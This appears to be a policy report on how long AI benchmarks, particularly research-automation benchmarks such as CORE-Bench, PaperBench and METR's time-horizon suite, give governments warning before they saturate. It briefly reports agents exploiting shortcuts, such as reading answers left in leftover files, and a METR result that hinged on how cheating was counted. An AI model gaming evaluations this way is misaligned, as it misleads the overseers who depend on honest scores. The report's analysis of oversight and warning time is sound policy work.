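# How Much Warning a New AI Research Benchmark Gives Governments Before It Saturates

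## The warning-time problem and its parts

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), came out in 2020. It consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks MMLU scores over time. GPT-3, the strongest language model when MMLU came out, scored 43.9%, where random guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't get much higher by answering correctly, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A gap of a point or two between two of these models may be due to chance. MMLU is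 now saturated, which means the best systems' scores are so tightly bunched near its ceiling that it no longer separates them.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that older ones were more saturated on average. A government that wants to know when AI systems begin to do AI research could watch a benchmark made of research tasks, but it would be useful as a warning only while scores still have room to rise. The warning-time problem is how long that period lasts and whether a government can complete a response within it.

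### What a research-automation benchmark tests

A research-automation benchmark is one whose tasks are parts of AI research, such as reproducing a paper, training a model or designing an experiment. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide that research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The existing benchmarks they name (SWE-bench, MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench) cover these activities unevenly, mostly testing software engineering and closely related work. Chan and colleagues call for more tests of how well AI systems come up with ideas and choose among them.

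PaperBench shows how a test can turn research into a number. Starace and colleagues introduced it in *PaperBench* (2025) to test whether an AI agent (a system that works through many steps on its own) can reproduce published AI research from scratch. They wrote a grading scheme for each paper and had that paper's authors check it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which uses a lighter version of the benchmark, describes the scheme as a tree of weighted pass-or-fail criteria. A language model grades the agent's work, and the score is the weighted share of criteria passed. Starace and colleagues also had people attempt the work. Such experiments give an expert baseline, the score that skilled humans reach on the same tasks under stated conditions.

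Chan, Padarath and colleagues treat scores on AI research benchmarks as a leading indicator, but caution that real research has vaguer goals, longer projects and messier feedback than a benchmark can capture. Rising scores therefore show that AI is getting closer to automating research, but may not show how far it still has to go.

### Why a government might act on a score

The target event, which governments want warning of, is AI doing enough of a laboratory's research to speed up AI progress substantially. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how such a speed-up could feed on itself, as better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. They calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI took over all of the research,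 the returns to research effort stayed at their historical level and no other bottleneck appeared. Those are large assumptions. The researchers themselves list computing power, data and slow training runs as possible brakes, and they call the evidence on compute mixed. But even a government that doubts the tenfold figure could still have a problem, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up.

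Officials then face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. If they act before the evidence is strong, they may write ineffective or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for stronger evidence, serious harm may happen first.

One solution is a trigger, a score or other measured result that a government chooses in advance to set off an action. Officials can then debate the threshold before much depends on it, and they need not reopen the debate when a system crosses it.

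AI companies already do something similar through if-then commitments in their voluntary safety frameworks, under which a company applies stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Most of these frameworks describe the level in words, but two of those that Bengio and colleagues tabulate use benchmark scores. xAI set thresholds on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and Magic, a smaller developer, set numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks and listed automated AI research among the risks. In 2025 several developers tightened their safeguards because new models had set off early-warning alerts, or because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. So a trigger can lead to action, at least when a company sets the rule for itself.

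Proposals for governments are similar. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know when to restrain AI development, and that they should do so before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out ways for the United States to moderate when companies develop AIs above a specified capability level. They wrote it a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on such tools. Any such rule needs a way to tell whether a system is above the specified level.

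In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend concrete triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, but they are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that researchers had designed to last, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their significance at the time. The observation about milestones is weaker evidence against trip wires than it looks, since governments had generally attached no legal consequence to the milestones beforehand. But thresholds are hard to specify, as recent drafting shows. In November 2026 California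 and Congress put forward proposals, none of them yet law, for emergency powers to shut AI systems down. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary on the compliance blog Bureau of AI, objects that the proposals leave the triggers undefined.

### Six dates and the time between them

Emergency planners call the time between a warning and the event lead time. New Orleans built its assisted evacuation plan around a lead time of at least 72 hours, according to WWNO's *Evacuating New Orleans* (2022). Although the forecasters had done their job, Hurricane Ida strengthened too quickly in August 2021 to give the city that much time, and the mayor could not order a citywide evacuation. A warning is useful only if the lead time is longer than the time needed to evacuate.

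With a benchmark, the evacuation is the making of a rule, and six dates decide whether the rule comes in time.

| Date | What happens | Who knows first |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The makers publish the benchmark | Everyone |
| Trigger crossed | A system reaches the score that the government fixed in advance | The laboratory that built the system |
| Government informed | Officials learn of that score | Officials, or the public along with them |
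| Saturation | The best systems' scores bunch near the ceiling | Laboratories |
| Target event | AI does enough of a laboratory's research to speed up AI progress substantially | The laboratory, if it is measuring |
| Binding measure in force | A rule begins to bind someone | Everyone |

If events happen in the order the table lists them, the government fails because its binding measure comes after everything it was meant to precede. Only part of that order is fixed. The release must come before the trigger, and officials cannot learn of a score before a system reaches it, but the binding measure and the target event can come at almost any point.

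The *lifetime* of a benchmark runs from its release to its saturation. The *remaining time* is the part of the lifetime left after a system has crossed the trigger. The *reporting delay* runs from the day a laboratory has a capability to the day a government learns of it. The *response time* runs from the government's first formal step, such as the introduction of a bill, to the day a measure binds someone. A law that a legislature has passed but that takes effect next year binds nobody yet, so the response time is still running. The *margin* is what remains once both delays have come off:

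margin = time available − reporting delay − response time

If the margin is negative, the government acts too late. The formula can overstate the margin because it assumes that officials take the first formal step on the day they learn of the result. Any weeks they spend deciding whether to believe the result reduce the margin further.

Outsiders can look up a release date or the date of a law, but the reporting delay is much harder to observe. Laboratories use new systems internally first, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, and could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. A published benchmark score is therefore out of date by an amount that only the laboratory knows. As of September 2026, mandatory reporting rules either did not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or did not specify which indicators a company must report. *The Closing Window*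 describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know that it exists.

### Acting at release and acting at a trigger

The time available depends on how a government uses the benchmark. A government that treats the release itself as a sign that researchers expect these abilities to matter can start work then and has until the benchmark saturates. If it waits for a trigger, such as a particular score, it has only the time left between that trigger and saturation.

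A government that waits for the trigger gets evidence in return. On release day, officials know only that someone has written hard tasks and that current systems do badly on most of them, which is a weak basis for a binding rule. After the trigger, they can point to a result. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend a middle course in which governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, which moves part of the response time ahead of the trigger.

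The reporting delay reduces the margin in both cases. A government that waits for a trigger learns of it late and so starts late. A government that starts at release avoids that problem, but it will set its deadline too late if it estimates the benchmark's lifetime from published scores, because the best systems inside laboratories will have reached the ceiling before the published date, by the length of the delay.

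The remaining time also depends on where officials set the trigger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a hypothetical government-led project, recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that developers must report and those that would pause development. The same reasoning applies to benchmark scores. A trigger at 30% leaves more time than one at 80%, but reaching it is weaker evidence that AI can do research. The expert baseline is an appealing trigger because matching the experts is easy to understand, but it leaves almost no time on a benchmark where experts score close to the ceiling.

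All of this counts time up to saturation, which is only a stand-in for the target event. Saturation is useful because anyone can date it approximately from published scores, whereas the target event happens inside a company and may have no clear day. Either may come first. If AI systems master every task on a benchmark but still cannot do the parts of research it leaves out, saturation comes first, and the government has more time than its margin suggests. But a laboratory may also speed up its research with systems that still fail some of the benchmark's tasks. The target event then comes first, and a government with a positive margin can still be late.

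In an invented example, a benchmark comes out in month 0. Published scores cross the trigger in month 14 and saturate in month 24, so the lifetime is 24 months and the remaining time is 10. The reporting delay is 3 months, so systems inside the laboratories crossed the trigger in month 11 and saturated the benchmark in month 21. The response time is 18 months. A government that starts at release has its measure in force in month 18, 3 months before the laboratories' systems saturate the benchmark. A government that waits for published scores to cross the trigger has its measure in force in month 32, 11 months after the laboratories' systems saturate the benchmark. The last two columns of the table replace saturation with the target event, placed first in month 30 and then in month 15.

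| Government starts | Margin in months | Measure in force | If the target event comes in month 30 | If it comes in month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 24 − 3 − 18 = 3 | Month 18 | 12 months early | 3 months late |
| At the trigger | 10 − 3 − 18 = −11 | Month 32 | 2 months late | 17 months late |

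## How benchmark lifetimes are measured and what they show

Saturation has no official date, so researchers have to choose a rule for when a benchmark's lifetime ended. On some benchmarks, the choice of rule almost doubles the measured lifetime.

### Three rules for the end date

Depending on the rule used, a benchmark's lifetime ends when a system first matches the expert baseline, when a system reaches a fixed score (often 90%), or when the best systems' scores are too close together to rank. The last rule is closest to what saturation means.

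GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, has a different lifetime under each definition. It came out in November 2023, when GPT-4 scored 38.8%. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts the expert baseline at 81.2%. OpenAI's o3 passed that in late 2024 with 87.7%, so the benchmark lasted about 13 months by the expert-baseline rule. It lasted about 24 months by the 90% rule, because the best score didn't pass 90% until towards the end of 2025. The loss of separation between top scores is harder to date. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* lists the top five scores at some point after September 2025, and they range from 82.9% to 87.7%, close enough to count as saturated by that study's measure. Separation had therefore gone by about month 23, and perhaps well before. A government that had planned around the 90%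 rule would have seen AI pass the expert baseline almost a year before it expected the benchmark to saturate.

Each rule also fails in its own way. An expert baseline can be far below the maximum score. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports a human baseline of about 80% and a best system score of 84.3% on a test of questions about images. That left nearly 16 points in which the benchmark could still measure progress.

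A fixed score has the opposite problem, because it may be higher than any system can honestly reach. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a system passes one if its fix satisfies a set of automatic tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that people stop using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would therefore score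 below 84%. OpenAI also found that the public tasks had leaked into training data, so a score of 90% would have been stronger evidence of leaked answers than of skill.

Whether a benchmark appears saturated also depends on how the test is run. In October 2026 the news site EconoTimes reported two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure and describes the benchmark as saturated, although the score with the standard harness was 37.3 points below the maximum.

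Changing only the scoring can have a similar effect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 easy questions in families of four closely related prompts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, so by that measure the benchmark was nearly saturated on the day of release. When models had to succeed consistently across a whole family, the same five scored 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%, which was enough of a spread to distinguish them.

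### Putting a number on the loss of separation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* expresses the third rule as a formula, called a saturation index, that ranges from 0 to 1. The index compares the score gap between the first- and fifth-best models on a benchmark with the expected error in that gap.

The error comes from the size of the test. A model that answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly has an ordinary standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), which shrinks as the test grows. The researchers replace *n* with its square root, which they call the effective test size. Their sample includes a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions, and with the full *n* these would have had almost no error and would hardly ever have counted as saturated. The rest is short:

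error of a score = √(s(1 − s) / √n)

error of the difference = √(error of first² + error of fifth²)

R = (first score − fifth score) / error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the gap is small relative to the error, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. The researchers count a benchmark as saturated when its index is 0.7 or higher.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and an effective test size of 20, and the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth scores 0.88. The errors of the two scores are about 0.061 and 0.073, and the error of the difference is 0.095. R is then 0.04/0.095, or 0.42, and the index is about 0.84, so the benchmark is saturated. If the formula uses all 400 questions instead, with the same scores, the error of the difference falls to 0.021, R rises to 1.89 and the index falls to about 0.03.

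Neither number quite matches an ordinary significance test. By the usual 95% standard, a gap is significant when R, calculated with the full test size, exceeds 1.96. At 1.89, the gap between the two models falls just short, so an index of 0.03 is misleadingly low. But using the square root overcorrects on large tests. With scores like these on 400 questions, the index treats five models as inseparable if they are within about 5.7 points of each other, while the ordinary test can distinguish them once the gap reaches about 4.1 points. On any test with more than about 116 questions, the index reaches its threshold while the ordinary test can still tell the models apart.

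The researchers checked how much such choices matter by varying the number of models (*k*) and the exponent on the test size (α, where 0.5 gives the square root and 1 gives the full size).

| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that stay in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 models against top 5 | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0.5 against α = 0 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 0.5 against α = 1 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

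There are five saturation categories, from very low to very high. The rank correlations show that the order of benchmarks hardly changes, and the researchers say that most moves are between neighbouring categories. The index is therefore good enough for comparing which kinds of benchmark saturate more. It is much less reliable for dating saturation, because the end date is the day the index crosses 0.7, and fewer than one benchmark in five keeps its category when the index uses the full test size.

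The index can also count a benchmark as saturated when scores are well below its ceiling, which affects measured lifetimes. The study's definition of saturation requires scores near the ceiling, and it calls bunching at lower scores stagnation. But the formula has no term for the ceiling, because the researchers use the best score so far as a stand-in. LiveBench, whose makers regularly refresh its questions, gets an index of 0.99 with the top models around 79%. A test of a few hundred questions where models score about half already counts as saturated if five models are within nine points of each other, which could happen on the day of release.

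The index can also fall again. The five GPQA Diamond scores give an index of 0.80 using the study's figure of 564 questions, or 0.88 using the Diamond set's actual 198. Later in 2025 a model reached 93%. Adding that model to the top of the same list doubles the gap between first and fifth place and lowers the index to 0.34, so the benchmark would count as unsaturated until competitors catch up. An end date based on this rule is safe only if the index stays high through several rounds of new models.

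### What large samples of benchmarks show

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated, 14 very highly. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The difference isn't statistically significant. The first figure stands out because those benchmarks were so new, some of them only a month or so old.

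The study's sampling method may partly explain why older benchmarks aren't far more saturated than newer ones. To be included, most benchmarks had to appear in at least five reports that major AI developers published between 2022 and 2025. Developers have little reason to keep reporting a test on which every model scores the same, so benchmarks that saturated long ago probably appeared in too few of these reports to qualify. The older benchmarks left in the sample would then be unusually durable.

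Some benchmark makers keep their test questions private so that models can't train on them. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and it concludes that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But it had only four private benchmarks, so a different result for one of them would have changed the private saturation rate by 25 percentage points. The study could easily have missed a modest or even fairly large benefit from privacy. It also found no meaningful difference between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks, and that result deserves more trust because the two groups had 28 and 31 benchmarks.

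Larger tests were less saturated, and the researchers treat size and age as the two best predictors of saturation. Part of the size result comes from the index formula itself, which includes the number of questions. Scores of 0.92 and 0.88 give an index of 0.84 on a test with 400 questions, but 0.41 on one with 10,000.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, covered many more benchmarks in less detail. It collected results on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public repository, tracked the record score on each over time, and used an algorithm to sort the curves by shape. Of 1,079 curves, 460 rose steadily, 378 came close to their final level early and then flattened, and 241, more than a fifth, stayed flat for a long time and then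 jumped. A flat score therefore does not reliably mean that a government has plenty of time before a benchmark saturates.

These curves can't give a typical lifetime. The researchers kept only curves with at least five record results spread over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks and excluded any that systems finished within months. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The repository was also incomplete. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers by hand, found 14 with record results, and estimated from these that Papers With Code held about a third of all such results. Fourteen papers is a small sample, but even if coverage was twice as good, many records would still be missing, which would make curves look flat when they weren't or push their end dates back.

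### Dated lifetimes, from ImageNet to Humanity's Last Exam

Well-known benchmarks have better records, and most can be dated to within a month or two. The table gives the rule used to set each end date, because no single rule works for all of them.

| Benchmark | Released | End date and rule | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | Human baseline, February 2015; best score flat from 2021 | 6 or 12 years |
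| Winograd schemas | 2011 | About 90%, 2019 | 8 years |
| GLUE | April 2018 | Human baseline, June 2019 | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | Human baseline, January 2021 | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Expert baseline, December 2023; leading models bunched from 2024 | 39 months |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | Expert baseline, December 2024; 90%, late 2025 | 13 or 24 months |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 90%, November 2025 | 17 months |
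| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026, with the best score at 80.9% | 18 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Best score 48.4% in February 2026 | More than 12 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 98% by October 2026 | At most 15 months |

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has two end dates because it is scored in two ways. With five guesses allowed per picture, a Microsoft system beat the human error rate in 2015. With a single guess, the best accuracy was 91% in 2021, and Stanford HAI found that it rose by only 0.1 points in 2022. Winograd schemas are sentences containing a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test.

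GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, and SuperGLUE was meant to be a harder, longer-lasting replacement for GLUE. Google's T5 came within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE less than six months after the benchmark's release, but no system passed that score for another 14 months. Douwe Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2023, on the blog of their company Contextual AI, that systems saturated GLUE within a year and SuperGLUE even faster. The claim about SuperGLUE is wrong by the human-baseline rule, and holds only if nearly matching the human score counts as saturation.

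The rules can also disagree in the other direction. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options and more than 12,000 questions, had ended by the fixed-score rule once Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 90% in November 2025. In early 2026, the top five models scored between 88.6% and 91.2%, according to Stanford HAI. Those scores give a saturation index of 0.67, just under the threshold, so by that measure the benchmark could still separate the leading models, though only barely.

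Secondary accounts of these scores should be read carefully. The text of the AI Index says that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose to close to 100% in 2025, but the best score on the leaderboard it prints is 76.8%, as of February 2026. The first figure is apparently a percentage of the human baseline and the second a percentage of tasks solved, so mistaking the first for a raw score would date saturation far too early. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

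Specialists in many subjects wrote the roughly 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam to be at the limit of their knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues published the benchmark on 24 January 2025 in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and the best model they tested scored 8.3%. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. On 12 February 2026 the best score was still below that, at 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Human experts score about 90% in their own fields.

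### Whether lifetimes have shortened

The AI Index states that benchmarks intended to be challenging for years now saturate in months. Its example is Humanity's Last Exam, on which models gained 30 points in one year, but they reached only 38.3%, far from saturation. Elsewhere the report says that harder tests often stay useful for a few years. Both statements could be true if they describe different benchmarks.

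The most familiar picture of shrinking lifetimes is a chart that Kiela and colleagues published in 2021. It puts the best system at a benchmark's release at −1 and human performance at 0, and places every later score X in between:

(X − human) / |start − human|

If systems start at 70% and humans score 90%, a result of 80% appears at −0.5. The lines for older benchmarks climb slowly over many years, while the line for GLUE is almost vertical. But a line's steepness depends on how far below humans the systems started. A benchmark on which they start 50 points below needs five times the gain to reach human level as one on which they start ten points below. When the group added newer benchmarks in 2023, Contextual AI noted that the new lines were slightly less steep. It attributed this to harder tests and to a change in how people used them, with models now answering after seeing a few examples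 or none, where earlier systems had trained on each task.

The table shows one large drop in benchmark lifetimes, from six years or more for ImageNet and the Winograd schemas to 14 months for GLUE, which came out in 2018. It doesn't show a steady decline since then. Of the later benchmarks, only GPQA Diamond reached its baseline faster than GLUE, by about a month. MMLU came out more than two years after GLUE and lasted almost three times as long.

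Benchmark makers have kept lifetimes from collapsing by releasing tests on which models start with lower scores, so lifetimes alone hide part of the speedup in progress. One way to allow for this is to compare how quickly scores rose over a similar number of points. On MMLU, in the early 2020s, the best score went from 43.9% to 86.4% in about 30 months, or 1.4 points a month. On GPQA Diamond it went from 38.8% to 87.7% in 13 months, or 3.8 points a month, and on Humanity's Last Exam it rose by 40 points in just under 13 months, or 3.2 a month. Both newer rates are more than twice MMLU's, although a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another, and some of the rise comes from better tools. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research, an agent that spends up to half an hour gathering and combining information, scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam less than three weeks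 after the test's release, when the previous leaders had scored about 9%.

Lists of saturated benchmarks exaggerate the decline in benchmark lifetimes because they leave out recent benchmarks that have not saturated yet. A benchmark from January 2025 can appear on a list made in December 2026 only if it saturated within 23 months, while one from 2010 had 16 years to qualify. Suppose that half of all benchmarks last one year and half last five, and that this never changes. On a list made at the end of 2026, benchmarks released in 2018 would have an average lifetime of three years, because both kinds would have had time to saturate. Those released in 2024 would have an average of one year, two-thirds lower, because the five-year benchmarks would still be missing.

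*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* names ARC-AGI (first released in 2019) and BIG-Bench Hard as expert-designed tests that were still unsaturated in its data despite long exposure. A benchmark can also seem to last because no one is testing newer models on it. The AI Index reports that, as of 2025, no model had reached the human score of 74.4% on Video-MMMU, which tests what models learn from educational videos. But the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models it shows are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, all from 2024.

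### Counting benchmarks that have not saturated yet

Leaving Humanity's Last Exam out of an average lifetime biases the average downwards, because doing so excludes a benchmark for having lasted. Entering its lifetime as 12 months also biases the average downwards, because that treats the last check of its scores as the point of saturation. Statisticians call such a lifetime censored, meaning that they know only that it exceeds some value. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they developed survival analysis to deal with it.

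The standard technique, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, takes each end date in order, calculates the share of benchmarks still under observation that survived it, and multiplies those shares together. A censored benchmark counts as under observation until its last known date and is then removed without being counted as an ending. The next table applies this method to six benchmarks released since 2018, using the human or expert baseline rule. Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified are censored because systems were still below the baseline on both when the record ended.

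| Month | What happens | Under observation | Estimated share still below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Last score for Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | 100% |
| 13 | GPQA Diamond reaches its baseline | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 14 | GLUE reaches its baseline | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 18 | OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 60% |
| 20 | SuperGLUE reaches its baseline | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 39 | MMLU reaches its baseline | 1 | 0% |

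The estimated median lifetime is 20 months, when the share of benchmarks still unsaturated first falls below half. The median of the four completed lifetimes alone is 17 months, and treating the two censored lifetimes as complete would give a median of 16.

Survival analysis can also use less precise dates. Scores on GPQA Diamond passed 90% at some point between two sets of results, and the benchmark stopped separating models at some point before one of them. Some versions of the method handle such cases by using the probability that the lifetime ended within the possible range, so they don't need an exact date.

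Kaplan–Meier assumes that a censored case would have gone on much like those still under observation, which fits benchmarks badly. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified because its scores no longer meant much, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page in its collection of benchmark results, now labels the benchmark as flawed. A government watching it for a warning would have lost that source the month OpenAI dropped it, whatever the human baseline was. If abandonment counts as an ending, the share falls to 40% at month 18, and the median becomes 18 months.

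With only six benchmarks, one more long-lived case would move either median by months. All six are also famous, but there is only weak evidence that famous benchmarks saturate faster because every laboratory works on them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found more saturation among highly cited benchmarks, but no significant link after accounting for their age.

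## How long research-automation benchmarks have lasted

Research-automation benchmarks have a short track record, because the best known came out between September 2024 and April 2025. Their record is also harder to interpret than that of question-and-answer tests. An agent's score on a research task depends heavily on the software around the model and on how the grader treats unexpected solutions, so a benchmark can saturate without any change in the models.

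### CORE-Bench and its regrading

CORE-Bench came out in September 2024 and tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from the original code and data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE-Bench Hard, the hardest of the benchmark's three levels. The agent gets the paper's code, data and README file, but no instructions for setting up the software. It has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. There are 45 tasks, from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and the score is the share the agent gets right. The benchmark's makers had run every task by hand three times, so the expert baseline is in effect 100%. The best system at launch scored about 20%.

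The makers of CORE-Bench declared it solved on 3 December 2025 (Holistic Agent Leaderboard, *Insights*), about 15 months after its release. Until late November, the record on their leaderboard was 51%, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In *CORE-Bench is solved* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, one of the makers, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with their standard harness and 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The makers then checked the remaining failures by hand, found eight correct answers that the grader had rejected, and removed one task because its dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%, with two tasks failed.

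The grader had rejected correct answers because of a rule that looked sensible in 2024. The benchmark's makers had run each task three times and used the results to set a range of acceptable answers. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a mistake. Some questions also had more than one valid reading. Kapoor points out that these faults were much less apparent when the best agents scored 20%. OpenAI had the same experience with the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

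CORE-Bench's makers had planned to open a second, private set of papers once an agent passed 80%. But the published record went from 51% to 95% in one step, so the benchmark reached that threshold and saturated on the same day. Under the original grading, the score was 78%, which would not have reached the threshold.

A lower trigger score would have given some warning only if someone had tried other harnesses sooner. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, scored 44% in the benchmark makers' harness and 62% in Claude Code. But no harness was best for every model, and Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code. A government that sets a trigger score would therefore also have to decide who searches for the best harness and how thoroughly.

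Nadgir and colleagues later used the agents' logs to find more faults in the benchmark. Fifteen tasks contained errors, and 20 had shortcuts, such as an answer the agent could read in files left over from an earlier run. The agents might not have really solved the benchmark, so the researchers built a corrected version with 39 tasks. The best agent scored 100% on it, and several others missed one task. The top five scores give a saturation index of 0.85. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, scores 94.9% on the corrected version, so the corrections hardly change the end date.

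Two agents solved all 19 additional tasks, which came mainly from other fields, including physics, engineering and economics. CORE-Bench leaves out large tasks. It includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and requires only some of a paper's results.

### MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench

OpenAI released MLE-bench in October 2024. It uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best prediction model for a dataset. The AI agent trains a model and submits its predictions, and the grader compares its result with the contest's human leaderboard. The score is the share of contests in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best result at launch, 16.9%. Every task has human results for comparison, but there is no obvious expert baseline for the whole benchmark, because a person who wins a medal in one contest may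 not win one in the next.

RE-Bench followed in November 2024. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster. Scores are continuous, with 0 for the starting solution and 1 for a strong reference solution. METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. By the expert-baseline rule, RE-Bench therefore had a lifetime of zero at two hours and was not yet saturated at eight. A trigger set at "expert level" on such a test needs to specify how much time the experts get.

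PaperBench, from April 2025, uses 20 machine-learning papers, and the best agent at launch scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues gave doctoral-level researchers 48 hours on three of the papers. The researchers scored 41.4%, and the best model scored 26.6% on the same three. An agent could therefore match the experts while still almost 59 points below a perfect score, so the choice of end-date rule matters even more here than for GPQA Diamond.

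### METR's time-horizon tasks

METR put RE-Bench into a larger suite that measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. The first version came out in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. A model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

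chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

This suite can saturate even though it has no maximum score, because its tasks only go up to a certain length. Estimating *h* requires both tasks that the model mostly solves and tasks that it mostly fails. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses one half at a length beyond the data, so the horizon becomes an extrapolation and saturation appears as a widening error range.

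| Date | What happened to the suite |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | First version, with 170 tasks; the best horizon is about an hour |
| December 2025 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 29 January 2026 | Version 1.1, with 228 tasks |
| 20 February 2026 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours |
| 8 May 2026 | METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable |
| 26 June 2026 | METR finds that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depends heavily on the treatment of cheating |
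| 20 November 2026 | Update with longer and more open-ended tasks |

The error range was already wide by the end of 2025. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, with an upper limit more than four times the estimate. Version 1.1 was meant to fix this. It raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which significantly narrowed the intervals for recent models, according to the release announcement (METR, 2026).

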